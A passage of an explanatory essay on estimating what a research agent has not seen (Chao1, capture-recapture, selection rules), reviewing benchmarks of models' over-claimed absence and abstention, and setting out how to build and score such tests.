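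The survival rate was much lower for manuscripts than for works. The team estimated how many more manuscripts it would take for every missing work to turn up at least once, which gave an original total of about 40,600 manuscripts and a survival rate of 9.0% (range 7.5% to 10.7%). Historians using a very different method, based on medieval library catalogues, had estimated a similar rate of about 7% for ordinary manuscripts. The survival rate for works ranged from 38.6% in English to 81.0% in Irish.

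Chao1 gives a valid minimum even when works had unequal chances of surviving, as Kestemont and colleagues emphasise, but it assumes that the manuscripts are independent draws from the same population. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object to this assumption because scribes copied manuscripts from earlier ones for centuries while others were being destroyed, so an early loss could prevent all the later copies that would have descended from it. The method also treats a manuscript from 1200 as equivalent to one from 1450.

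Camps and colleagues simulated the copying and destruction instead. They got a survival rate of 40% to 50% for French works, compared with 53.5% from Chao1, and about 1% for French manuscripts, compared with 5.4%. When they applied Chao1 to their simulated works, where they knew the true answer, it overstated survival by a factor of two. The error on the historical data may be smaller because, as they acknowledge, the number of surviving copies per work follows a different pattern in the simulation. Still, Chao1's higher survival rates are what one would expect from a formula that gives a minimum number of losses. "At most about two-thirds of the works survive" is therefore easier to defend than "68.3% survive".

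Small collections also cause trouble, because Chao1 is very sensitive to the number of items seen twice when that number is small. Macedo (2025), in *Modeling the Invisible*, applied Chao1 to 23 chivalric works from the Iberian Peninsula and estimated that about 54 once existed. For the Castilian works alone, the estimate was more than 60, with a range extending past 170. The Castilian works are a subset of the Iberian ones, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. Macedo lists 21 Castilian works, 16 of which survive in a single copy. If three of the others each survived in two copies, the estimate would be 64, and if only two did, it would be 85.

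An agent could use the same formulas to estimate how many ways there are to stop people interrupting nurses. Suppose 40 documents each describe one method. Among the 12 different methods they describe, six appear once and three appear twice. Good–Turing gives a 6/40 = 15% chance that the next document will describe a new method, which could also help the agent decide when to stop searching. Chao1 gives an estimate of at least 36/6 = 6 methods not yet seen, for a total of at least 18.

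But some web pages are copies of others. Suppose two of the six methods seen once come from press releases, and the agent also reads a reprint of each on another site. Now four methods have been seen once and five twice, so the estimate of missing methods drops from six to 1.6, although the agent has learned nothing new. An agent that skips documents about methods it already knows will see almost everything only once, which will sharply raise the estimate. Counting "vest" and "tabard" as two methods will also raise it. Before counting, the agent has to remove copies, merge synonyms and keep the repeats that come from different hospitals.

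### Matching the calculation to the claim

An agent doesn't need any of these calculations to claim that something exists, and none of them can show that it is absent. For claims between those two, the right calculation depends on what the agent wants to report.

| Claim | Calculation | What it needs | When no estimate is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 7% of hospitals do this" | Rule of three | Random draws, with a clear yes or no for each hospital | The cases came from a search, and nothing shows how it selected them |
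| "About 20% of hospitals do this" | Meng's decomposition | An outside count for a similar sample, or a defensible range for the bias | Nothing limits the bias |
| "About 50 hospitals do this" | Capture-recapture | Two searches that reach hospitals by unrelated routes, and reliable matching | The overlap is tiny, or both searches have the same favourites |
| "There are at least 18 methods" | Chao1 | Independent sightings, without copies or synonyms | Few or no methods appear twice |

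An agent that knows the direction of a bias but not its size may still be able to give a limit. In the example with famous and obscure hospitals, knowing that both searches favoured the famous ones would justify treating 50 as a low estimate, but not picking 100 instead.

An agent with 40 search results will usually have to report that it cannot estimate the share of hospitals that use vests, because one document in 40 is consistent with both of the earlier extremes, one hospital in 400 and one in five. If the agent has evidence that the true share lies between them, it can give that range. Without such evidence, it has no basis for giving any range or for calling the use of vests "rare".

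The agent can still report the hospitals it found. After the two searches, it could write: "I found 38 hospitals that use vests. There are probably more, because both searches favoured hospitals that publish trials. I can't estimate how many more, or what share of all hospitals use vests."

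## How well current models distinguish unknown from absent

An agent that knows every formula it needs can still reach a wrong conclusion if it mistakes a partial source for a complete one. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of a model's ability to avoid this mistake. In some, the model reads a short record and must decide whether it justifies answering "no". In others, the model can search, and the test measures whether it refrains from answering when it hasn't found an answer.

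### Same facts, different coverage

In August 2026 Min and colleagues published CROWN-QA, a benchmark built on their rule that answering "no" requires a complete source that covers the whole question. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs about invented records, such as student transcripts, grant rules, drug contraindications and conference proceedings. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings in one version and from the "highlights digest" in the other.

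The model has to choose between the labels Certified-Negative, which means that the evidence justifies answering "no", and Unknown, which means that it does not. The right label is Certified-Negative for the master index and Unknown for the digest.

The over-closure rate is the share of Unknown cases that the model labels Certified-Negative. The under-closure rate is the share of Certified-Negative cases that it labels Unknown. Min and colleagues also apply a stricter test by counting the pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always answers "no" gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs, and a model that flips a coin gets a quarter of the pairs.

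In tests of three small or mid-sized models with a plain prompt, over-closure was 37% for Qwen3.5-9B, 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-4-12B. Under-closure was lower for all three, at 22%, 12% and 1% respectively. Haiku got both versions right in 48% of pairs, Qwen in 43% and Gemma in 23%, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

Real agents may do worse than this. Even the plain prompt includes a cue, the question of whether "the observed absence licenses a negative answer". An agent halfway through a report on hospitals gets no such cue and can write "none" without considering "unknown".

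### When a source only implies its coverage

Some pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one, either by stating the coverage outright ("this is the complete list") or by paraphrasing it ("the official registry"). When Min and colleagues gave the models explicit rules and asked them to reason step by step, all three models got both versions right in at least 95% of these pairs.

The models did far worse when the name of the source was the only clue. Four names implied a complete source (system of record, master index, canonical register and definitive index), and four implied a selection (activity feed, update bulletin, highlights digest and briefing summary). Under four of the seven prompts, the models treated the partial sources almost as if they were complete. They correctly answered "no" for 82% to 100% of the complete sources, but chose Unknown for only 0% to 28% of the partial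 ones. Under three of those prompts, Gemma never chose Unknown for a partial source.

Across all seven prompts, the highest accuracy on partial sources was 58%, which Qwen reached when asked to check its first answer. But Qwen had mostly become more cautious about everything. Its accuracy on complete sources fell to 54%, and it got both versions right in just 14% of pairs. It must therefore have given both versions the same answer in about 83% of pairs, so it was hardly using the name of the source.

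Some of the labels could be wrong. Min and colleagues set them by design and inspected a sample, but they report no scores for human readers. A reader could reasonably doubt, for example, that a "canonical register" has no gaps. That doubt would excuse a model for answering Unknown too often, but the models mostly answered Unknown too rarely. The Unknown label is harder to dispute for highlights, which are a selection by definition.

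A source can also be complete but have the wrong scope, such as an index of the main track when the question covers every track. The models handled these cases better than partial sources. With the plain prompt, they answered "no" to both versions in 13% to 54% of pairs with a mismatched scope, compared with 57% to 98% of pairs with a partial source. The higher rate for partial sources is a concern for web research, because search results are usually partial and often don't indicate what they leave out.

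### Prompts that trade one error for the other

Min and colleagues tried six other prompts. The table gives three percentages for each model: over-closure, under-closure and pairs with both versions right.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| Rules | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
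| Rules and "if uncertain, answer Unknown" | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rules and a self-check | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
| Certificate and step-by-step reasoning | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

Explaining the rules helped all three models overall, although Haiku and Gemma also became more likely to answer Unknown when the evidence justified "no". The self-check cut Qwen's over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. Qwen got fewer pairs right than before, so its over-closure rate alone gives a misleading picture of the self-check's effect. Gemma's over-closure rose from 45% to 52%.

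Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rules raised every model's pair score, but the gains were uneven. Qwen's accuracy rose by 35 points on sources explicitly described as partial, but fell by 4 points on sources where this was only implied and by 11 on sources with the wrong scope. Reasoning seems to have helped Qwen apply explicit clues but not find implicit ones.

Other pairs contain a trap, where the text prominently mentions a complete source that the extract does not come from. Haiku's accuracy on the partial versions of these pairs fell 37 points when it reasoned step by step before filling in a certificate.

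The certificate is a short form with three fields, where the model records what the question covers, what the evidence covers and whether it is complete, and whether the evidence covers the whole question. Only the last field counts towards the score, but the other two help locate the mistake. When a certificate was wrong, the first error was most often in the description of the evidence (50% of the time for Qwen, 45% for Haiku and 72% for Gemma). About a quarter of the errors began with a misreading of the question. For Gemma, only 1% began in the final judgement.

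Gemma could combine the two scopes once it had identified them correctly, but it kept describing partial evidence as complete. This pattern suggests that repeating the rule would do little for a model like Gemma. However, a script sorted these errors by comparing each field with the benchmark's own description, and a model's written answers may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

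CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of questions based on real documents, about half on conference proceedings in computational linguistics and half on American drug labels. Each set has three versions. In the proceedings sets, the model sees all the titles from two collections, all the titles from only one, or a selection from both. The question covers both collections, so "no" is justified only when the model sees all the titles from both.

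The table shows how often each model was right when it had the rules and reasoned step by step.

| Model | Both collections in full | One collection in full | Selection from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 94% | 3% |

All three models detected when a whole collection was missing, but Haiku and Gemma usually did not detect that the list was only a selection. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt did better on the selection than on the single collection. Qwen did well on the selection under some prompts, but in one of those cases, where it had the rules and answered directly, it chose Unknown every time, so it was right about every incomplete list and wrong about every complete one.

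For the drug labels, one question is whether the warnings section for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the whole section, one numbered subsection, or the label's Highlights, which carry a notice that they do not include everything needed to use the drug. With the rules and step-by-step reasoning, the models chose Unknown every time they saw only one subsection and 85% to 100% of the time they saw only the Highlights. The notice probably explains much of the difference from the results on the proceedings, although drug labels are also laid out very differently from lists of titles.

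### Distrusting a complete source

Belardinelli and colleagues found the opposite error when they told models exactly how to treat missing facts. Their benchmark has 960 questions, which pair each of 320 scenarios with three instructions: treat every missing fact as unknown, treat every missing fact as false, or treat missing facts as false only if they belong to listed kinds (a locally closed world).

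DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77% of the 192 scenarios where the instruction could change the answer. Its weakness was the locally closed world, where it correctly answered "no" only 62% of the time when the missing fact was of a listed kind. Llama 4 Scout was right in 5% of those cases. When the missing fact was not of a listed kind, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "unknown" every time.

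Much of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because in many scenarios the facts determine the answer regardless of the instruction. A program that ignored the instructions and always applied one fixed rule could score 70% overall without getting any of the 192 scenarios fully right.

Models also struggled to keep a justified "no" when the instructions changed. Belardinelli and colleagues first declared every kind of fact complete, then replaced this with a shorter list. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still covered the fact in question, so the answer should have stayed "no". Mistral Small went back to "unknown" in 79% of these conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 4%.

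In a test with one complete source and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated the complete source as possibly incomplete 5% of the time, but it treated a missing entry in the partial source as proof of absence 30% of the time.

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, got all three versions right in 99% of the 192 scenarios. So the questions are clear enough to answer, and a language model can follow a stated rule about coverage.

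The two benchmarks tested different models, so their results do not show exactly why the errors reversed. One likely reason is that Belardinelli and colleagues told the models which facts were complete, while many CROWN-QA pairs required them to infer this. Some prompts also stated that facts were open by default, which may have encouraged the models to answer "unknown". Developers cannot assume that an agent errs in only one direction, and a fix for false claims of absence could easily make the agent answer "unknown" even when a register is complete.

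### Stronger models with the answer removed

Neither benchmark included the strongest models available in late 2026. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related skill. They used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and for each question they hid the articles that supported the answer and any other passage that contained it. The search tool still returned five passages for every query, as search tools normally do, so the model had no signal that its search had failed.

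The prompt allowed the models to answer "unknown", but they almost never did. Results for the two sets of questions were:

| Model | Answered "unknown" | Correct from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% and 41% | 15% and 9% | 51% and 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% and 2.3% | 35% and 28% | 35% and 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% and 2.0% | 42% and 41% | 53% and 50% |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Haiku but abstained much less, so it gave about as many wrong answers. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower for all three models, because the scoring looked for exact strings and could miss correct answers worded differently. Adding an instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised abstention to between 11% and 21% for the two stronger models. When the search tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results,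 they still abstained less than 5% of the time.

When a search fails, an agent that answers from memory may still help a user who wants a fact. Readers of a research report, though, will assume that its statements rest on the documents the agent found, and they can't tell a remembered fact from a wrong guess.

The test provides less evidence about absence claims, because every question had an answer and the models were given no reason to reply "there is none". The results show that these models do not treat a lack of evidence as a reason to hold back, but they don't show whether the same models would conclude from a failed search that, for example, no hospital diverts its calls.

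Older models had a similar weakness. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly from 2025, on 200 questions with a modified copy of Wikipedia. Each page on the way to the answer could be discovered only from the page before it. The researchers recorded which pages a model had visited and checked what it already knew, so they could judge whether it had enough evidence to answer.

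The F1 score for refusals is high only if a model usually refuses when it lacks evidence and seldom refuses otherwise. GPT-5 scored 9%. The best score was 54%, from Doubao-1.6-Flash, which answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 lacked sufficient evidence on only about 42 of the 200 questions, so its score is based on few cases.

In Song and colleagues' results, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each answered 50.5% of the questions correctly, but Grok-4's refusal score was 38%, about four times GPT-5's. This is a partial counterexample to their suggestion that competence and humility are fundamentally in tension in these models.

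Figures for newer models also vary widely. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These questions test what a model can recall without documents, so a model that reliably admits it doesn't remember a fact could still treat 40 search results as a representative sample of the world's hospitals.

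### How searching affects restraint

Search gives a model more information, but it can also make an unanswerable question look answerable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions in its benchmark, OverSearchQA, have no definite answer. Some ask about the future or about unsolved problems, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

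With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24%. The rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative loss of 12.8%.

Search reduced correct abstention in most of the models, but the effect was modest in all except one. Hermes3-3B, a very small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The published average without search looks a little too high, because the nine individual figures average 53.6%.

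Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini make between 0 and 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but its correct abstentions kept falling as it searched more. An agent that keeps searching when it lacks evidence may therefore become more willing to answer without having found anything that settles the question.

The content of the retrieved documents made a much bigger difference. Xie and colleagues had a model classify the documents found for unanswerable questions. Some appeared to support an answer, and others indicated that there was none, for example through a statement that something was uncertain. The six models in this analysis abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the classified documents appeared to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none.

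But only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were of the second kind. People mostly write about what they know. A hospital that diverts its calls might publish a page about it, but hardly anyone would publish a page saying that nobody has surveyed how hospitals handle calls. So an agent can't rely on finding a document that states the answer is unknown.

The gap between 16% and 99% probably overstates the effect of such documents. The questions they cover, such as famous unsolved problems, may be easier to recognise as unanswerable even without them. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind to the index for each question, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the search tool may have ranked the added documents too low, or that other documents outnumbered them.

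### Noticing gaps and completing lists

A model must also be able to notice when something is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately by giving models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The task required no knowledge of the subject, only a comparison of the two texts.

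The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%, where a perfect score requires listing every missing line and no others. On computer code, no model scored above 40%. Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which they had to find added lines. They scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to one another, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Newer models have since replaced all 14 that were tested, so the scores don't show what a current agent can do.

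The test is still relevant to the design of a research agent. If 10 of a group's 12 hospital managers have replied, the agent has to notice which two have not. An agent that can run code could compare the list of managers with the list of replies exactly, without relying on attention. Code helps less when a subagent's summary has dropped a qualifier, because the original may not be in the context to compare it with.

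Claims such as "these are the only hospitals" require a complete list as well as the ability to spot gaps. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 900 research tasks, many of which involve listing every item that meets certain conditions. One task is to list all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An answer is fully correct only if it contains every right item and no wrong ones.

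When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent led with 66% of answers fully correct, and GPT-5 Pro had 65%. The Gemini agent missed at least one correct item in about 24% of its answers, and in another 10% it found every correct item but added something wrong. Agents have improved since then, so these figures are a better guide to the task's difficulty than to current agents' performance.

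Some failures occurred because the agent stopped looking. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that appeared to contain all the data for one task, said that it could not open the file, and stopped. Agents also sometimes stop before checking every condition. Gupta and colleagues see the decision to stop as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", but they score only the final list. An agent that returns nine of ten items gets the same score whether it calls the list complete or warns that there may be more. That warning is important to a user deciding whether to rely on a claim that these are the only items.

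Many of the tasks also name an authoritative source, such as World Bank data, so the agent has a defined place to look and can tell when it has looked at everything. A question about how hospitals prevent interruptions names no such source, so a high score on these tasks would not show that an agent can judge its coverage of the open web.

### Claims about how common something is

None of these benchmarks scores claims that something is rare. Their results are still relevant to frequency claims, because an agent that mistakes a digest of highlights for a full index will probably also calculate proportions from it. Incomplete lists can also distort proportions, and Gupta and colleagues report that agents often find most of the items but miss the obscure ones.

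The study of 4,900 scientific summaries and the Spanish plume test give more direct evidence that models overstate what they have read, but the errors in both are about what the documents say. Neither study tested whether a model could judge how common certain cases were in a population from a sample that over-represented them.

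## Building a test in which the sample decides the answer

To find out whether an agent limits its claims to what its sample supports, a tester needs questions whose correct answers depend on how the documents reached the agent. Testers can seldom get such questions from real cases because nobody knows, for example, how many hospitals divert their calls. A tester who invents the hospitals knows this number and can work out exactly what a given set of documents supports.

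### The construction, step by step

1. Write a closed collection, meaning one whose full contents the tester knows. It could consist of 40 reports, one from each hospital in an invented region. Every report has to state what happens to phone calls during the medicine round, so that silence never needs interpreting.
2. Decide how often the thing in question exists, and make many versions of the collection to match. For example, one hospital might divert its calls in half of the regions and none in the other half.
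3. Choose a rule for which reports the agent sees. The rule could be a lottery, the top results of a search, only the hospitals that are still open, or only the reports in one archive.
4. Apply the rule and ask for a claim, such as how many hospitals use vests, whether a certain hospital is the only one, or whether any hospital diverts its calls.
5. Work out the correct answer from the rule and from whatever else the agent knows.
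6. Find another rule that could have produced the same reports but leads to a different answer, and ask again.

An agent that ignores the rule will give the same answer both times, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

When no formula gives the correct answer, the tester can estimate it by simulation. A program creates thousands of regions, applies the rule to each, discards those where the reports differ from what the agent saw, and counts how often the claim is true in the rest. The agent also needs the figures from step 2. Without them, two careful agents could start from different probabilities and reach different answers without either being wrong.

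### What experiments on people add

Economists and psychologists have built similar tests for people. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it also showed a few from the other side. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

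In one round, people who saw 150 and guessed "above" were then shown 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. The median estimate was 110 in a control group that saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers, and 120 among people who had to work out the hidden numbers.

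Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The main group averaged 0.49, but few people consistently scored near the middle. Among participants whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

Almost 80% of participants gave the right figure when Enke asked for the average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. In a repeat of the experiment, a one-line hint to pay attention to what the computer had not shown reduced the average score from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback on earlier rounds made no difference.

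A test for agents can use both the control group and the hint. If an agent fails the ordinary item but passes when the prompt describes the missing reports, it can do the arithmetic. If it passes with only the hint, it can reason about unseen reports but doesn't do so unprompted. Enke found that people ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. An agent might pass with 20 short reports but fail in the middle of a long investigation, so some items should be long.

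Enke's participants all knew the rule, but a research agent seldom has that information. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) varied how much people knew about the rule. Each of 186 students had an urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only about a tenth of the blue ones. If 10% of the balls in the urn are red, about 53% of the balls shown will be red.

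One group knew the whole rule, another knew only that some draws stayed hidden, and the third heard nothing about hidden draws. The right answer was 60% in about a third of cases. The fully informed group chose 60% in 31% of guesses, the partly informed group in 53%, and the uninformed group in 57%. All three groups were about equally confident.

The warning that some draws were missing barely helped, and most research agents are in the same position as the group that received only that warning. They may know that a search engine ranks its results but not how. A tester should therefore write some items that give the full selection rule, some that mention only that documents are missing, and some that mention neither. When the agent doesn't know the full rule, there may be no single correct number, but the tester can check whether the agent gives a wider range or lowers its confidence.

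*Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that are closer to claims such as "only small hospitals do this". The researchers showed 100 students 20 small birds from an invented island, all with "plaxium blood". Some students learned that scientists had collected only small birds, and others that they had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many out of ten pigeons, owls, mice and other animals would have plaxium blood.

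Estimates were lower when the scientists had selected animals for plaxium than when they had selected small birds. This is the right direction, because if mice had plaxium, a search for plaxium would probably have found some of them, while a search for small birds could not have. In a second experiment, with 225 people and with rocks instead of birds, the selection rule made no clear difference after two examples but a large one after six or twelve. In a third, with 789 people, the rule should have had less effect when the kinds of rock missing from the sample were rare anyway, but Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

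These results show that people take the selection rule into account, but not whether they do so enough, because the question of how many owls have plaxium has no exact answer. Enke used questions with exact answers and could measure how far each estimate fell short. A test for agents also needs exact answers, because an agent could adjust its estimate slightly in the right direction and still be badly wrong.

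### One item with three rules

The following prompt would work as an item:

> A region has 40 hospitals. Each has filed one report stating whether it diverts phone calls during the medicine round. In half of all such regions, exactly one hospital diverts its calls, and in the other half none does. A clerk has copied 20 of the 40 reports for you. Does any hospital in the region divert its calls? Answer "yes", "none" or "unknown", and give the probability that one does.

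None of the 20 reports describes diverted calls. The tester uses the same reports in all three versions and changes only the sentence about how the clerk chose them.

| What the clerk did | Chance of copying the report if one hospital diverts its calls | Correct probability that one does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved any report of diverted calls to the front of the pile, shuffled the rest and copied the first 20 | 100% | 0% | "None" |
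| Shuffled the whole pile and copied the first 20 | 50% | 33% | "Unknown" |
| Moved any report of diverted calls to the back of the pile, shuffled the rest and copied the first 20 | 0% | 50% | "Unknown" |

When the clerk moves such reports to the front, the agent would have seen any that existed. But it could not have seen one if the clerk moved them to the back, so in that case its estimate should stay at 50%.

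For the full shuffle, the earlier formula for a failed search gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or a third. To test the wording "probably none", the tester can keep the full shuffle and reduce the region to 21 hospitals. The clerk then leaves out only one report, and the probability falls to 4.5%.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose three agents take this test. The first always answers "unknown" and gives a probability of 50%. The second always answers "none" and gives 0%. The third reads the rule and gives the correct answers from the table.

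Over-closure, under-closure and paired accuracy work as they do in CROWN-QA. Here the front-of-pile version forms one pair with the full shuffle and another with the back-of-pile version.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, measures the stated probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and what turns out to be true, counting 1 if a hospital diverts its calls and 0 if none does. Lower is better, and an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25. If the correct probability is *p* and the agent states *q*, its average score is

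(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part depends on the agent, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The agent therefore loses points if it overstates or understates its confidence. Enke paid participants on the same principle, subtracting 0.2 times the squared error of an estimate from a maximum of 18 euros.

| | Always "unknown" | Always "none" | Reads the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions right | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
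| Over-closure | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Under-closure | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs right | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Even the agent that reads the rule can't reach a Brier score of zero, because it can't know which of the possible regions it is in. The tester knows *p* in an invented collection, so they can remove the effect of chance by scoring only (*q* − *p*)². The average scores are then 0.09, 0.12 and 0.

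The tester should count a garbled reply as wrong, as Min and colleagues did in CROWN-QA, and not as "unknown". Otherwise an agent could earn credit for caution by breaking the required format. The tester also needs many sets of reports. With 400 independent pairs, the margin of error on paired accuracy is about five percentage points.

### Asking for a number

To test a frequency claim, suppose two of the same 20 reports describe vests. The tester asks the agent to estimate how many of the region's 40 hospitals use them and to give a range that is 95% likely to contain the answer. Before the agent sees the reports, every number from 0 to 40 is equally likely.

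- If the clerk moved all reports of vests to the front, exactly two hospitals use them.
- If the clerk shuffled the whole pile, the range is two to eight.
- If the clerk set out to copy two reports with vests and 18 without, any number from two to 22 is equally likely. The two in 20 reflects the clerk's plan, and says nothing more about the region than that at least two hospitals use vests and at least 18 do not.

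An agent that takes 10% of the sample and reports "about four hospitals" every time has a reasonable estimate only for the full shuffle.

Over many items, about 95% of an agent's 95% ranges should contain the true number. This is the coverage of its intervals, which is different from the coverage of a source. An agent could reach 100% by always answering "0 to 40", so the tester should also compare the width of each range with that of the narrowest range the rule allows.

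The same method works for uniqueness claims. If one report describes a hospital using vests and the question is whether that hospital is the only one that does, the tester calculates the chance that at least one of the unseen hospitals uses them too.

### Grading a written report

In real use, agents write prose, and a direct question makes the task easier for them. In *PhantomBench*, six models treated invented concepts as real in 16% of answers when asked whether the concept existed, but in 33% when asked what it meant. Some items should therefore ask for a short report on how the region's hospitals prevent interruptions, and the prompt should not mention diverted calls or missing reports.

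The tester then has to turn the agent's sentences into claims that can be right or wrong, and should decide how to do this before reading any answers.

| The agent writes | The claim to grade |
|---|---|
| "No hospital in the region diverts its calls" | The number is zero |
| "There is no evidence that any hospital diverts its calls" | The number is zero, unless the agent says where it looked |
| "None of the 20 reports describes diverted calls" | A true statement about the reports, which counts as "unknown" for the region |
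| "Vests are rare in the region" | At most three of the 40 hospitals use them |
| "Eastfield was the first hospital to use vests" | No other hospital in the region used them earlier |
| "Eastfield appears to be the only one" | The chance that there is another is below 20% |

Several of these conversions are debatable. "No evidence" can mean that a search found nothing or that there is nothing to find, and the tester could ask a few readers what they would conclude from it. The cut-off for "rare" is a convention, here just under 10%. If changing it to 5% or 20% changes which agent does best, the tester should report that. The tester can also ask the agent what share it meant by "rare", but only after grading the original text, because the question may prompt the agent to reconsider.

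A language model can do much of the grading if people check its judgments first. *PhantomBench* used one to judge whether an answer abstained, and on a sample of 120 answers it agreed with four human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Sorting answers into finer categories, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for more context, was much harder. Agreement was only about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, both between the model and people and among the people. A few clearly defined claims are therefore a better basis for grading than a long list of kinds of caution.

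The grader should also check every claim, not just the overall tone. Of 64 abstentions that *PhantomBench* examined by hand, 17% contained false or invented information elsewhere in the answer. An agent could similarly open with a careful paragraph about its sources and then call a hospital "the first" in its conclusion.

### Letting the agent search

If the agent runs its own searches, the tester can't control exactly which reports it reads. But the tester can connect the search tool to the closed collection and vary what the index includes. One version includes all 40 hospitals, and another includes only the 20 whose reports are in a certain archive. The tool's help page gives the inclusion rule, so the agent can find it if it looks.

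Afterwards, the tester can measure how good the search was by replacing each hospital's report in turn with a report of diverted calls and repeating the agent's queries each time. Suppose the substituted report appears in the results in 12 of the 40 repeats. The search then had a detection probability of at most 0.3, since the agent might not have opened the report or noticed the relevant line. If the agent initially thought there was a 50% chance that a hospital in the region diverts its calls, finding nothing should have lowered that only to 41% or a little above. The agent would not be justified in writing "none", even if no hospital in the region diverts its calls.

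### Passing without understanding the rule

An agent may learn to rely on cue words. If "complete" appears only in versions where the answer is "none", the agent can pass by looking for that word. The clerk's instructions reduce this risk because two of them differ only in the words "front" and "back". But those words could become cues too, so in some items the clerk should copy the last 20 reports, which reverses the words' meaning. Min and colleagues used each of their source names in all five subject areas and rejected items that an obvious difference in a name or year would give away. A tester can also train a simple program that only counts words. If it predicts the answers better than chance, the wording needs revising.

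An agent can also pass from memory if the collection is real, as it was in Chandradevan and colleagues' test. Invented hospitals avoid this. The tester can check by asking the question without any reports, and the agent should then give the starting probability of 50%. But an agent may recognise an invented region as a test and take more care than usual, so it is worth including some real documents that are too recent for the model to have learned.

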